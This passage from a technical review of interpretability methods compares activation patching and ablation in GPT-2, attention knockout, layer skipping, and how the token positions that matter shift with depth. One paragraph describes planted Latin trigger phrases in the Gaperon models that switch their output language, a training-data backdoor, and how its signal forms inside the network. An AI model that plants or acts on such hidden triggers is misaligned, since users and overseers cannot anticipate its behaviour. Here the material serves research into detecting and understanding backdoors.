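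Similar prompts can't fully explain the result, because the model matters too. The same kind of prompt gave a correlation of 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. A low correlation across all heads may also exaggerate the disagreement about the important ones, since many heads have effects close to zero and small differences can reorder them. In the indirect object circuit, however, the order of the strongest heads also changes.

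### Which heads each ranking misses

The table shows the effects of seven heads from that circuit in GPT-2 small, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs. Each effect is a change in the logit difference, and the ranks are out of 144.

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
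| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Restoring head 9.9 has a larger effect than restoring any other head, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.294. Restoring head 9.6 also helps a lot, but the intact model does better without it. A researcher who only removed heads might conclude that head 9.6 makes the right answer less likely.

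The corrupted prompts replace all the names and repeat none of them. A name mover's clean output already favours "Mary", so restoring it supplies the answer even in a prompt that doesn't mention her. In the clean run, other heads supply the same answer or adjust their outputs, so removing one name mover has little effect. Ranking by NIE therefore places the name movers and their closest backups too low. Four backup heads that behave like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE.

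Ranking by PIE misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Restoring head 5.5 brings back a signal that one name has occurred twice, which normally steers the name movers towards the other name. But the corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so the name movers have no "Mary" to copy. The circuit's nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads all rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only 5.5 does by PIE.

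Choosing prompts with little interaction can hide part of the circuit. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the names instead of replacing them, the two rankings nearly agreed, but all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26 by NIE. These included head 5.5, which ranks second when the names are replaced. After the swap, both prompts repeat a name, so comparing them no longer tests whether the model detects the repetition. Agreement between restoring and removing is reassuring only if the prompts differ in the respect the researcher wants to study.

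The PIE also varies so much across prompts that, for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, its standard deviation is larger than its average. A head's place in the ranking may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on a particular sentence.

### Interactions between components

INT describes how one component interacts with the rest of the model as a whole. When researchers remove several components together, the components also interact with each other. For a pair, Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the cross-interaction as

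xINT(A, B) = (damage from removing both) − (damage from removing A) − (damage from removing B)

In the max(A, B) example, xINT is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1, and in the A × B example it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. INT has the opposite sign in each case. A positive xINT means removing either part has a larger effect once the other has been removed.

In the greater-than task, removing GPT-2 small's MLP 1 lowers the score by 0.374 and removing MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517. Removing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops, so their functions partly overlap.

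In the indirect object circuit, all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that helps detect the repeated name have a negative xINT. An AND structure predicts this, because the S-inhibition heads pass on what the detecting heads write. Among the backups, heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 have a negative INT, which looks like redundancy with the name movers, but removing all three name movers changes the effect of each by at most 0.02. Head 10.2 has an INT close to zero, yet its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 after the same removal. A single-head INT therefore can't show which other heads a component can replace.

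A positive INT is just as ambiguous. The induction heads have one because they help only when the rest of the circuit is working. The negative name movers also have one, although they lower the right answer's score. Removing S-inhibition head 8.6 makes the induction heads less helpful and halves the harm done by the negative name movers. The AND and OR labels fit the simplest cases but not every relationship in this circuit.

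Interactions can make a larger removal less harmful than a smaller one. Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The drop was smaller with all heads replaced on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The 118 heads outside the circuit help while the circuit is intact, since removing them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is removed, they push the model towards the wrong name, and removing them too raises the logit difference by 1.08.

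This is a problem for any method that adds up single-component scores, because the total damage from a joint removal equals the sum of the NIEs plus an xINT term for every group of two or more components. The 26 circuit heads alone produce about 67 million such terms.

### A disagreement without interaction

Restoring and removing can disagree even when all effects add up perfectly. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simplified model that chooses between two answers according to the sign of a score:

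s(x) = u(x) + β₁α₁(x) + β₂α₂(x) + …

Here αᵢ(x) is the activity of component i on input x, βᵢ is the strength of its push on the decision, and u(x) is everything else. Let x_A be an input with a positive score and x_B one with a negative score. Copying component i from x_A into the run on x_B changes the score by

βᵢ(αᵢ(x_A) − αᵢ(x_B))

Deleting the component from the run on x_B changes the score by

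−βᵢαᵢ(x_B)

Patching measures the effect of the difference between a component's values on two inputs, while deletion measures the effect of its entire value on one of them. Either effect can be large when the other is small.

A component can therefore be sufficient to change a decision without being necessary for it. Suppose three components each have β = 1 and an activity of −0.5 on x_B and 1 on x_A, and let u be 0.5 on both inputs. The score on x_B is −1. Patching any one component raises the score by 1.5 to 0.5, which flips the decision. Deleting any one raises it by only 0.5 to −0.5, which leaves the decision unchanged.

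Khemais attributes this pattern to redundancy, but it also occurs without redundancy. With a single component and u = −0.5, the score on x_B is again −1, patching again gives +0.5, and deletion again gives −0.5. The results differ because deletion sets the activity to 0, which is only a third of the way from −0.5 to 1. If the researcher removed the component by giving it its value from the other input, restoring and removing would have effects of the same size in this model. The theorem therefore mainly shows that the choice of replacement value matters, whereas INT measures a disagreement that remains when both experiments use the same pair of prompts.

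Khemais also found the pattern in a small transformer trained to look up values by their keys. A marker indicated whether the displayed key was the real one or a disguised version that the network had to decode first. Patching the first layer's MLP output flipped the answer in 85% of cases, with a median recovery of 1.043, slightly above full recovery. After Khemais deleted the relevant directions from that block's weights, the network still answered 57% of the inputs in the affected format correctly. Nearly all its mistakes came from treating the disguised key as the real one, so the deletion had damaged the decoding step but not the lookup.

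These networks have four layers and no final normalisation, which makes the simplified model unusually accurate for them. But its predictions still got worse as the interaction between the deleted parts grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 deletions in five networks. Deleting a single head made one network decode undisguised keys on 93% of inputs, while it still handled disguised keys well. Deleting that head together with its layer's MLP block caused the opposite failure, which no test of the head alone could have predicted. The network then read 97.7% of disguised keys literally and answered 99.7% of the undisguised ones correctly.

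### Using both directions together

Since restoring and removing miss different structures, researchers can do both and compare the results. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this comparison to sort the connections in a circuit in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They assign a connection to an AND gate if only removal reveals it, to an OR gate if only restoration reveals it, and to what they call an ADDER gate if both do. In an ADDER gate, the contributions sum as in A + B.

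The gates also explain why circuits that pass different tests can contain different parts. The smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour contains every AND and ADDER connection but only one from each OR gate. The smallest set of connections whose removal breaks the behaviour contains every OR and ADDER connection but only one from each AND gate. Both therefore leave out connections that the model uses.

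The method needs comparable cutoffs for the two directions. Chen and colleagues point out that a mismatch can place ADDER connections in the wrong category. Even when both directions share a cutoff, its value can determine the label. Head 9.9, for example, has a PIE of 2.575 and an NIE of 0.294. If researchers applied the same rule to heads, it would count as part of an ADDER gate with a cutoff of 0.2 but as part of an OR gate with a cutoff of 0.5, because its NIE exceeds only the lower cutoff.

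### Searching for sets of components

Another response is to look directly for a set of components with a large joint effect. There are too many sets to test them all, so in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) search by gradient descent instead.

Their interventions remove original activation values by replacing them with values from another prompt. In one dataset, the original prompt is "The technician told the customer that she", and the replacement values come from the same prompt with "he" instead of "she". They divide the probability of the continuation "had completed the repair" by that of "could pay with cash". The score ℓ is the proportional change in this ratio after the intervention. If the ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.6, ℓ is 0.2.

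Each component i has a dial mᵢ between 0 and 1, and its output becomes

(1 − mᵢ) × (its ordinary output) + mᵢ × (its value from the other prompt)

All the dials start at 0.5. Gradient descent then adjusts them together to minimise

1/(1 + ℓ) + λ₁ Σ mᵢ + λ₂ Σ mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)

The first term falls as the joint effect grows. The second keeps the set small, and the third pushes every dial towards 0 or 1, since m(1 − m) is 0.25 when m is 0.5 and zero when m is 0 or 1. Both penalties start low and increase during the search so that the algorithm doesn't settle on a set too early. After each pass through the data, the algorithm selects the components whose dials are above 0.5, and it stops once the set is small enough.

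Yan and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. Top-k tests every component separately and selects those with the highest scores. Greedy search adds one component at a time, retesting all the remaining ones at each step. To select 40% of the 384 heads in GPT-2 medium, top-k needs 384 interventions on the dataset and greedy search needs about 47,000. The table gives ℓ for sets containing 20% of the heads, along with each method's running time.

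| Model | Top-k | Greedy | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.041 (0.5 min) | 0.045 (23 min) | 0.044 (0.8 min) |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.201 (2.8 min) | 0.224 (357 min) | 0.218 (1.6 min) |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.175 (29.4 min) | not run | 0.190 (3.5 min) |

The gradient search performed almost as well as greedy search with a small fraction of the computation. Its advantage over top-k was modest for these heads, which suggests that single-head scores are a reasonable guide on this task. Top-k did better when selecting 10% of the heads in Llama 3.2 1B, reaching 0.450 compared with 0.366 for the gradient search.

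With at most 5% of GPT-2 medium's individual MLP neurons, top-k reached a score of 103 after 17 hours, and the gradient search reached 68 million in about four minutes. In the nurse example from Vig and colleagues, changing the whole prompt multiplied the he-to-she ratio by about 94, which corresponds to a score of 93. Because the gradient search's neurons change the ratio so much more than the prompt does, the search has probably found a combination of clean and replaced values that pushes the model far outside its normal operation. Its score is therefore weak evidence about how the intact model produces its answer.

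A set of components chosen for its joint effect also differs from a complete circuit. The search can find redundant components, because removing all of them does much more damage than removing one. But the size penalty makes it less likely to include both halves of an AND structure, because removing either half already does all the damage. Yan and colleagues add that gradient descent may miss the best set and that the penalties need tuning for each problem.

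Researchers who already know part of a circuit can save computation by removing that part first and then retesting the other components, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* does in its search for GPT-2 backups. The growth in a candidate's effect after the removal combines its interactions with every subset of the removed components, and measuring it takes only two evaluations per candidate. When the three name movers are removed, this growth covers all the pairs and triples that include the candidate, and the one group of four, without a separate measurement for each.

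## How the important token positions change with depth

In most causal maps, the important activations are at an input word in the lower layers and at the last token in the upper layers. The design of a transformer makes some shift of this kind unavoidable, so we can learn little about a particular model from the shift alone.

If two prompts, A and B, have the same number of tokens and differ only at position k, which comes before the last position, N, then before the first layer their runs differ only in the vector at k. Copying that vector from A into the run on B makes it identical to the run on A, so the recovery score is exactly 1. Copying the vector at any other position changes nothing. After the last layer, only the vector at N still affects the next token, so copying it gives a recovery of 1 and copying any other gives 0.

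A language model predicts the next token from the last layer's output at the final position, so that layer's outputs at earlier positions are incidental to the prediction. The model can't use them to generate later tokens either, because attention in each layer reads only the output of the layer below, and no layer comes after the last.

At any depth in between, copying the vectors at every position from k to N gives a recovery of 1, because nothing else differs between the runs. These vectors together always carry the information about the changed token, but it can spread over several positions, and then copying any one of them may recover little. Only experiments can show at which layer the shift happens, how abrupt it is, and whether the information passes through other positions first.

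Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, located the shift for a single prompt in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The prompt lists five countries with their capitals and then asks about Russia. They replaced the residual stream at "Russia" with the one at "Japan" from an otherwise identical prompt. The model answered "Tokyo" when they did this at any layer up to 21, and "Moscow" from layer 22 on. A copied vector can influence only the layers above it, so the last layer at which copying changes the answer shows where other positions stop receiving information from that word.

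### Cutting attention between positions

Patching shows which position holds the information at a given depth. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout to find out when information moves between positions. They studied how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J complete statements such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple".

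An attention head at position r computes a score for every position c that it can read from, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight(r, c) = exp(score(r, c)) / Σ exp(score(r, c′))

The sum runs over all positions c′ up to r. Setting a score to minus infinity makes its weight exactly zero, so the head can no longer read from that position. Geva and colleagues used this method to block attention from the last position to either the subject ("Beats Music") or the other tokens, which express the relation ("is owned by"). They blocked it in every head across a window of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL, or five in GPT-J, and moved the window through the model. For each window, they measured the change in the probability of the right answer on about 1,200 prompts per model.

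Cutting off the relation lowered the probability by 35% to 45% in the most sensitive layers, and cutting off the subject lowered it by up to 60%. The relation's effect peaked in lower layers than the subject's. Within the subject, the last token mattered most. Cutting it off usually reduced the probability by 50% to 100%, and the prediction usually survived when it was the only subject token left connected. Geva and colleagues conclude that the last position first receives the relation, such as ownership, and then uses it to extract the matching fact from the subject.

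Part of the measured damage comes from cutting off the first token of the text rather than the subject or the relation. GPT-type models attend heavily to the first token, whatever it is, and a knockout redistributes the blocked weight among the remaining tokens. If a head gives 0.6 of its weight to the first token, 0.3 to the subject and 0.1 to the rest, cutting off the first token raises the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25. When Geva and colleagues left the first token connected, the largest drop from cutting off the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from cutting off the relation shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The two peaks still appeared in the same order.

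The width of the window matters here, as it does in causal tracing. Cutting the last position off from the relation in one layer at a time had no significant effect in GPT-2 XL, perhaps because information about the relation can reach the last position in several layers.

A knockout also blocks only the direct connection. If a token in between already carries information about the subject, the last position can get it from there. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) shows this in models that judge the safety of combined images and text. For pairs of prompts that differ in one word, blocking the final token from attending to that word in all layers preserved at least 92% of the difference in the verdict. This test alone would have made the decisive word look incidental, but its information was reaching the final token through the text after it. Blocking the final token from attending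 to that later text preserved only 18% to 51% of the difference in certain windows of layers, and blocking both routes preserved 12% to 20%.

It is uncertain how far the GPT-2 XL account extends to newer models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to factual recall at the last subject token than MLP blocks do. This is the same position as in GPT-2 XL, but with attention rather than MLP blocks as the main contributor.

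### Calendar arithmetic in three models

In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) compared interventions at input tokens with interventions at the last token, layer by layer. Their main task has 144 prompts of the form "Let's do some calendar math. Six months from August is", one for each combination of 12 intervals and 12 months. They took the month with the highest logit as the model's answer, even if another word scored higher. By this measure, Llama 3.1 8B was right on 95% of the prompts, Mistral 7B on 85% and Qwen 2.5 7B on 70%.

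They intervened by adding a steering vector, which is the difference between two averages. To change the input from August to May at layer 10, for example, they averaged the layer-10 vectors at "May" over all prompts containing it, subtracted the same average for "August", and added the result at "August". For the last token, they grouped the prompts by the month the model predicted, and took the difference between the last-token averages of two groups. They scored both kinds of intervention by how far the model's preference moved from the old answer to the new one:

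effect = (new logit − old logit) after − (new logit − old logit) before

In all three models, steering the input month worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and steering the last token worked in roughly the last third. Month names can be both inputs and answers here, so the early effect might have come from pushing the model directly towards a month name. Haim and McNamee therefore also steered the interval, such as "Six", and again found the effect in the early layers.

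They repeated the experiment with 49 prompts about days of the week and 144 about hours on a clock. To compare tasks, they defined a change point as the intermediate layer where the curves for the interval and the last token come closest. When they used a definition based on where the curves cross, the change points for the three tasks agreed to within 2.5% of the model's depth.

A change point is expected, because the architecture forces one curve to end at zero and the other to start there. All the prompts end in "is", so their last-token vectors are identical before the first layer, and the steering vector between any two answers at that position is zero. It can grow only as information about the answer reaches the last position. The late effect therefore shows when the model has put the answer there, but gives little evidence of when that position becomes able to control the output.

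Zahedi and colleagues measured this ability in Gemma 3 4B on country capitals and three other tasks. They pushed the last token's vector, by a distance equal to its own length, in the direction that the output layer uses to score a chosen word. From layer 6, 7 or 8 onward, depending on the task, this made the chosen word the top prediction in at least 90% of cases. An artificial push at the last token can therefore work long before the model's own answer appears there.

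The early effect also depends on the form of the intervention. When Haim and McNamee replaced the direction of an input token's vector with the average direction for another month, keeping the vector's length, the change had little effect at any layer. The same operation still worked at the last token in the late layers.

The agreement between the three tasks is weaker support than it seems, because all of them involve adding a number and wrapping around. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B uses one mechanism for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. The interval reaches the last token at layer 15 of 32, and the MLP block at layer 18 combines it with the starting month, day or hour. To find the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant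 part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". At least for Llama, the two replications therefore test the same computation again. They can't show that the change point would be the same for a task with open-ended answers, and Haim and McNamee acknowledge that they don't know how far their results generalise.

### How abrupt the shift can be

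*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) found an extremely sharp shift in which token positions matter when Llama 3 8B adds two numbers with a three-digit total. The model represents a three-digit number as a single token. Yan copied activations from one sum into another, either at the last position or at all the other positions, and checked whether the model gave the exact total of the sum they came from.

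| Copied after layer | Last position only | All other positions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 or earlier | 0% | about 99% |
| 17 or later | 100% | about 0% |

Removing attention confirmed the boundary. Setting the attention outputs to zero in layers 17 to 32 reduced accuracy to about 0%, while doing so only from layer 18 on left it at 99.9% or more. Layer 17 is therefore the last layer in which attention needs to move information from the other positions to the final one.

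The change may look more sudden than it is because the scoring gives credit only for the exact total. If the last position had received only one of the two numbers by layer 16, copying its activation would still score zero.

An experiment on sums of three numbers suggests that the transfer takes at least two layers. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, replaced each token's vector after 15 layers of Llama 3 8B with its average over prompts containing the same token at that position. This average keeps the number's identity but removes information about the other numbers. They then let the last token read from the others in only the next two layers, and afterwards only from itself and the first token of the text. The model still solved 99.5% of the sums it normally gets right. Performance dropped when they let the last token read from the others in only one layer.

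In Yan's numbering, those two layers are 16 and 17, so the transfer ends in the same place in both studies. The restricted model did less well on some other operations. It solved only 71% of the multiplications that the full model solves, so Mamidanna and colleagues have not shown that two layers are enough for arithmetic in general.

### Connectives and language triggers

The shift also appears in a task about the logic of sentences. In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) asked the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which each have 32 layers, to choose between "able" and "unable". In "He slept well last night, yet he was ___ to run this morning", the right choice is "unable". Replacing "yet" with "so" makes it "able". The answer also depends on the rest of the sentence, since "She breaks rules, so she was ___ to join the team" uses "so" but calls for "unable".

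Copying activations at the connective between the "so" and "yet" versions of the prompt changed the answer in the early-to-middle layers. Copying the whole residual stream at the last token had little effect in the lower layers, but began to flip the decision around layer 15. The results for Mistral were similar.

Bhattacharyya and Wein add that the higher layers mostly pass on the decision, and that swapping activations there can't reverse it. That can be true of the connective or of a single attention layer's output, but not of the full residual stream at the last token, because copying that vector after the last layer always produces the other prompt's answer. Their test set was also small, with 30 hand-checked examples. They patched only two positions, so their map doesn't show whether the information passes through another word between the connective and the last token.

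A much earlier shift occurs in models with a planted trigger. The developers of the Gaperon models put two three-word Latin phrases in the training data, one that makes the model switch from English to French and one that makes it switch to German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. In the corrupted run, they replaced the real trigger with a fake Latin phrase of the same length. They then restored the original activation at one layer and one trigger token at a time, and measured how much more likely the first word of a French or German continuation became.

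In nearly every case, the information became concentrated at the last token of the trigger within the first quarter of the layers. In the 24-billion-parameter model, this happened within the first four to seven layers, about as early as in the smaller models, even though the larger model has more layers. The last trigger token is also the last token of the prompt, so this is the same kind of shift as in arithmetic. Recognising a fixed phrase may require less processing than adding two numbers.

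In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined the nine-token French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model more closely. Restoring all nine positions recovered about 100% of the effect from the earliest layer, as the architecture requires. Restoring only the last position recovered an increasing share of the effect across layers 3 to 7 of 32. From layer 28 on, corrupting the first eight trigger tokens together had almost no effect.

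The lower end of that range depends on the corruption, which can change where a shift appears to start without changing where it ends. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger with noise, restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect, compared with 47% when they replaced it with common English words. The two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points at layers 7, 15 and 31. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that noise damages the other trigger positions so badly that the heads in layers 4 to 7 can't finish assembling the signal.

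### Stops along the way

The German trigger in the 1-billion-parameter model is the only exception to the early pattern. Its signal first appears at a token in the middle of the trigger and moves to the last trigger token only around layer 12. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that an attention head copies the signal from one position to the other. No such shift occurs for the French trigger in the same model or for either trigger in the two larger models.

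Small models may not generally work in two stages, since the pattern comes from one trigger in one model and Kulumba and colleagues estimate that German made up less than 1% of the training text. They couldn't get interpretable results for the German trigger even in the 8-billion-parameter model, although Lasnier and colleagues report a clean map for it.

Stronger evidence for an intermediate stop comes from a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) gave it instructions such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'" to find out where it stores the required length while it writes.

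Researchers compared a prompt asking for an eight-word sentence with one asking for a ten-word sentence. They let the model write the first seven words for the ten-word prompt, copied in an activation from the eight-word prompt, and checked whether "telescope" became more likely as the eighth word. Copying at "-word", the token after the number, had a strong effect from about layer 4, so information about the length had moved there from the number by then. The effect almost disappeared after layer 18. Three attention heads in that layer read the length from "-word", and their combined output is largest just before the sentence should end.

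This stop differs from the one in the German trigger because the model can read the length from "-word" again each time it writes a new word. But this reading happens at layer 18, and Dunefsky and colleagues conclude that the vectors at "-word" above that layer no longer affect when the sentence ends.

Maps made by copying one position at a time can also show overlaps and gaps between the layers where different positions matter. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which averages over 160 pairs of prompts, the words "short-term or long-term" matter in layers 12 to 26 and the final token in layers 20 to 35, so copying at either place has an effect in layers 20 to 26. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports a gap in a model that processes images and text. Copying at a word that names a shape changes the answer up to about layer 20, and copying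 at a later colon changes it from layer 23, but copying at any single token between them does not change it at any layer. The information must still be present in the layers in between, either divided among several positions or too weak at any one of them to change the answer. Finding it there would require copying several positions together.

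## Skipping whole layers in shallow and deep models

Copying activations between prompts shows which positions hold information at a given depth, but not how much each layer contributes to the result. To measure that, researchers skip a layer by passing the residual stream on unchanged, as if the layer weren't there. If hₛ is the stream after layer s, and a bar marks values in the altered run, skipping layer s means setting

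h̄ₛ = h̄ₛ₋₁

Skipping a layer sets the outputs of all its attention heads and its MLP block to zero, and the later layers then run as usual. Like any zero replacement, this can remove a constant that the rest of the network relies on, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues noted in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023).

### Why a model can lose a layer

Without residual connections, each layer of a network would receive only the output of the layer before, and deleting one would break the chain. A transformer's final stream is a sum instead. If fₗ is what layer l adds, a model with three layers computes

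h₃ = h₀ + f₁(h₀) + f₂(h₁) + f₃(h₂)

Skipping layer 2 removes its term and gives layer 3 the input h₁ instead of h₂, leaving h₀ + f₁(h₀) + f₃(h₁). In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) argue that this does little harm if layer 2 normally changes the residual stream only slightly. They also expect early layers to be harder to remove than late ones, because skipping an early layer alters the input of more layers.

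They measure how much the stream changes by the angle between its direction before and after a layer, divided by 180 degrees. Suppose the stream at the last token has length 100 and a layer adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The stream turns by 5.7 degrees, which gives a value of 0.03. The next layer rescales the stream before using it, so its input is almost the same whether or not the earlier layer ran.

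Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, write that residual connections may lead training to produce many short paths that do overlapping work. Losing one path then has little effect, and later components can partly compensate.

### Deleting and swapping single layers

Belrose and colleagues skipped each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn and found that only the first was crucial. Skipping any other layer barely raised the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. They also found that every layer moves the stream in a direction that reduces the loss at least 95% of the time. The movement is only weakly aligned with the best direction, but far more than it would be by chance. This is consistent with many layers each improving the prediction a little.

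Lad and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, using a million tokens of text. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. That range must exclude the first layer, since deleting it was catastrophic and spread the predictions thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers in Pythia was also catastrophic. In the middle layers, swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting one layer.

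The first layer is probably special because it completes the token embeddings. In Pythia, attention and the MLP block run in parallel within each layer, so the first MLP block receives only the current token. Later layers were always trained with its output present. This may also be why the first MLP block of GPT-2 small matters in so many unrelated tasks.

Models with more layers survived deletions better, but deleting one layer removes 8% of a 12-layer model and only 2% of a 48-layer model. GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, and Lad and colleagues suggest a similar reason, which is that a GPT-2 layer contains fewer parameters. GPT-2 was also trained with dropout, which may have made it more redundant.

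From these and other measurements, they proposed four stages of processing:

| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines neighbouring tokens into words and names | Deletion and swapping do severe damage, and attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds up information about each token from its context | Probes and patching find more, but the next-token prediction hardly improves |
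| Prediction ensembling | Turns that information into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common, and single deletions do little harm |
| Residual sharpening | Removes information that would blur the final prediction | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them, and sensitivity to deletion returns |

They call the evidence tentative. The stages overlap, and because they describe averages over ordinary text, a particular kind of token may follow a different pattern.

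Earlier researchers drew opposite conclusions from the same study of BERT about whether the order of layers matters. The swapping results suggest that this depends on how many layers move. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) swapped adjacent blocks of layers in an ordinary 24-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters. Swapping single layers did little harm except near the input. Accuracy fell quickly as the blocks grew, and swapping blocks of eight layers in the middle reduced it to chance.

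### Removing half the layers

Gromov and colleagues removed many layers at once. For a chosen number n, they found the n consecutive layers across which the stream's direction changed least, and deleted them. They then trained the remaining layers briefly on web text, a step they call healing.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then fell abruptly to the level of random guessing. The drop came after the removal of 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the first Qwen models. Healing helped only modestly on this test. But on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, removing any layers lowered the score.

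They conclude that early layers probably store much of the knowledge, while later layers support computations such as mathematical reasoning. The tests also differ in how easily damage to the model lowers the score. An MMLU answer stays correct as long as the right letter still scores highest, whereas a written solution needs many correct tokens in a row. If each token is right 99% of the time, a 100-token solution has no errors only 37% of the time. But HellaSwag doesn't require a long answer, so length can't explain every drop in score.

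After healing, the loss on web text rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, even at the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. The same layers can therefore look unnecessary, somewhat useful or essential, depending on the test.

Healing also changes what the test measures, from whether the intact model was using the deleted layers to whether the remaining layers can learn to do without them. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) tested about 53,000 combinations of removed layers in four models of up to 14 billion parameters, each with and without repair, and found that the best layers to remove depended on whether repair followed.

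### Which later layers change

Skipping a layer can lower accuracy because the layer changed the output directly or because it supplied something that later layers needed. The drop in accuracy alone doesn't show which. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) separated these effects, mainly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B.

They ran a prompt once normally and once with layer s skipped. For every later layer l, they compared what the layer added to the stream in the two runs:

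relative change = ‖(hₗ − hₗ₋₁) − (h̄ₗ − h̄ₗ₋₁)‖ / ‖hₗ − hₗ₋₁‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. Suppose layer l normally adds (3, 4), which has length 5, and adds (3, 1) after the skip. The difference is (0, 3), with length 3, so the relative change is 0.6. A value of 0 means that layer l adds the same vector with or without the skip.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed what later layers added, while skipping one in the second half changed it much less. Yet the late layers affected the model's output probabilities about as much as the early ones did. The late layers seem to adjust the prediction largely independently of each other. For example, if two layers each add 1 to the same logit, skipping either one lowers the logit by 1 without changing what the other adds.

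The main results come from 10 GSM8K problems. For each pair of layers, Csordás and colleagues report the largest change at any token in any of these problems, because a late layer might be needed only occasionally. A low maximum means that no token in the 10 problems showed a large effect, but a high maximum is weaker evidence because a single unusual token could have produced it. A test on 10 arithmetic problems would also miss a layer that matters only for other tasks, such as translation or poetry.

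### The current token and later tokens

The next experiment separated effects on the current token from effects on later ones. Csordás and colleagues picked a position in the text, skipped a layer at that position and every earlier position, and measured changes only at later positions. For example, if they skipped layer 60 for the first 30 tokens, they measured changes only from token 31 onwards, where layer 60 ran normally.

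Skipping layers in the second half now had almost no effect, apart from a few layers near the top. The late layers of Llama 3.1 70B therefore matter to the prediction at the current token, but the model hardly uses what they compute there when it processes later tokens.

Some decline is inevitable, because nothing the last layer computes at earlier positions can reach later tokens. But the architecture doesn't explain why the decline comes so early, because at the midpoint about 40 layers of attention remain that could carry the information forward.

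Other measurements change at about the same depth. In the middle of the model, the layers' contributions, especially those of attention, become much smaller relative to the stream. Most layers in the first half partly cancel what is already in the stream, while those in the second half strengthen it. Csordás and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the stream at an earlier layer to get a prediction from that layer. These predictions begin to approach the final one from around the midpoint.

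The relative contributions are small partly because the stream gets longer as layers add to it. A vector of length 10, added at right angles, turns a stream of length 20 by 26.6 degrees but a stream of length 100 by only 5.7 degrees. Training could make up for this by giving later layers larger weights, but most training methods include weight decay, which penalises large weights.

A weak total effect doesn't rule out specific connections between layers. In a separate test, Csordás and colleagues subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer and recomputed only that layer. They found isolated strong links, some between distant layers, as expected of mechanisms such as induction heads that span several layers.

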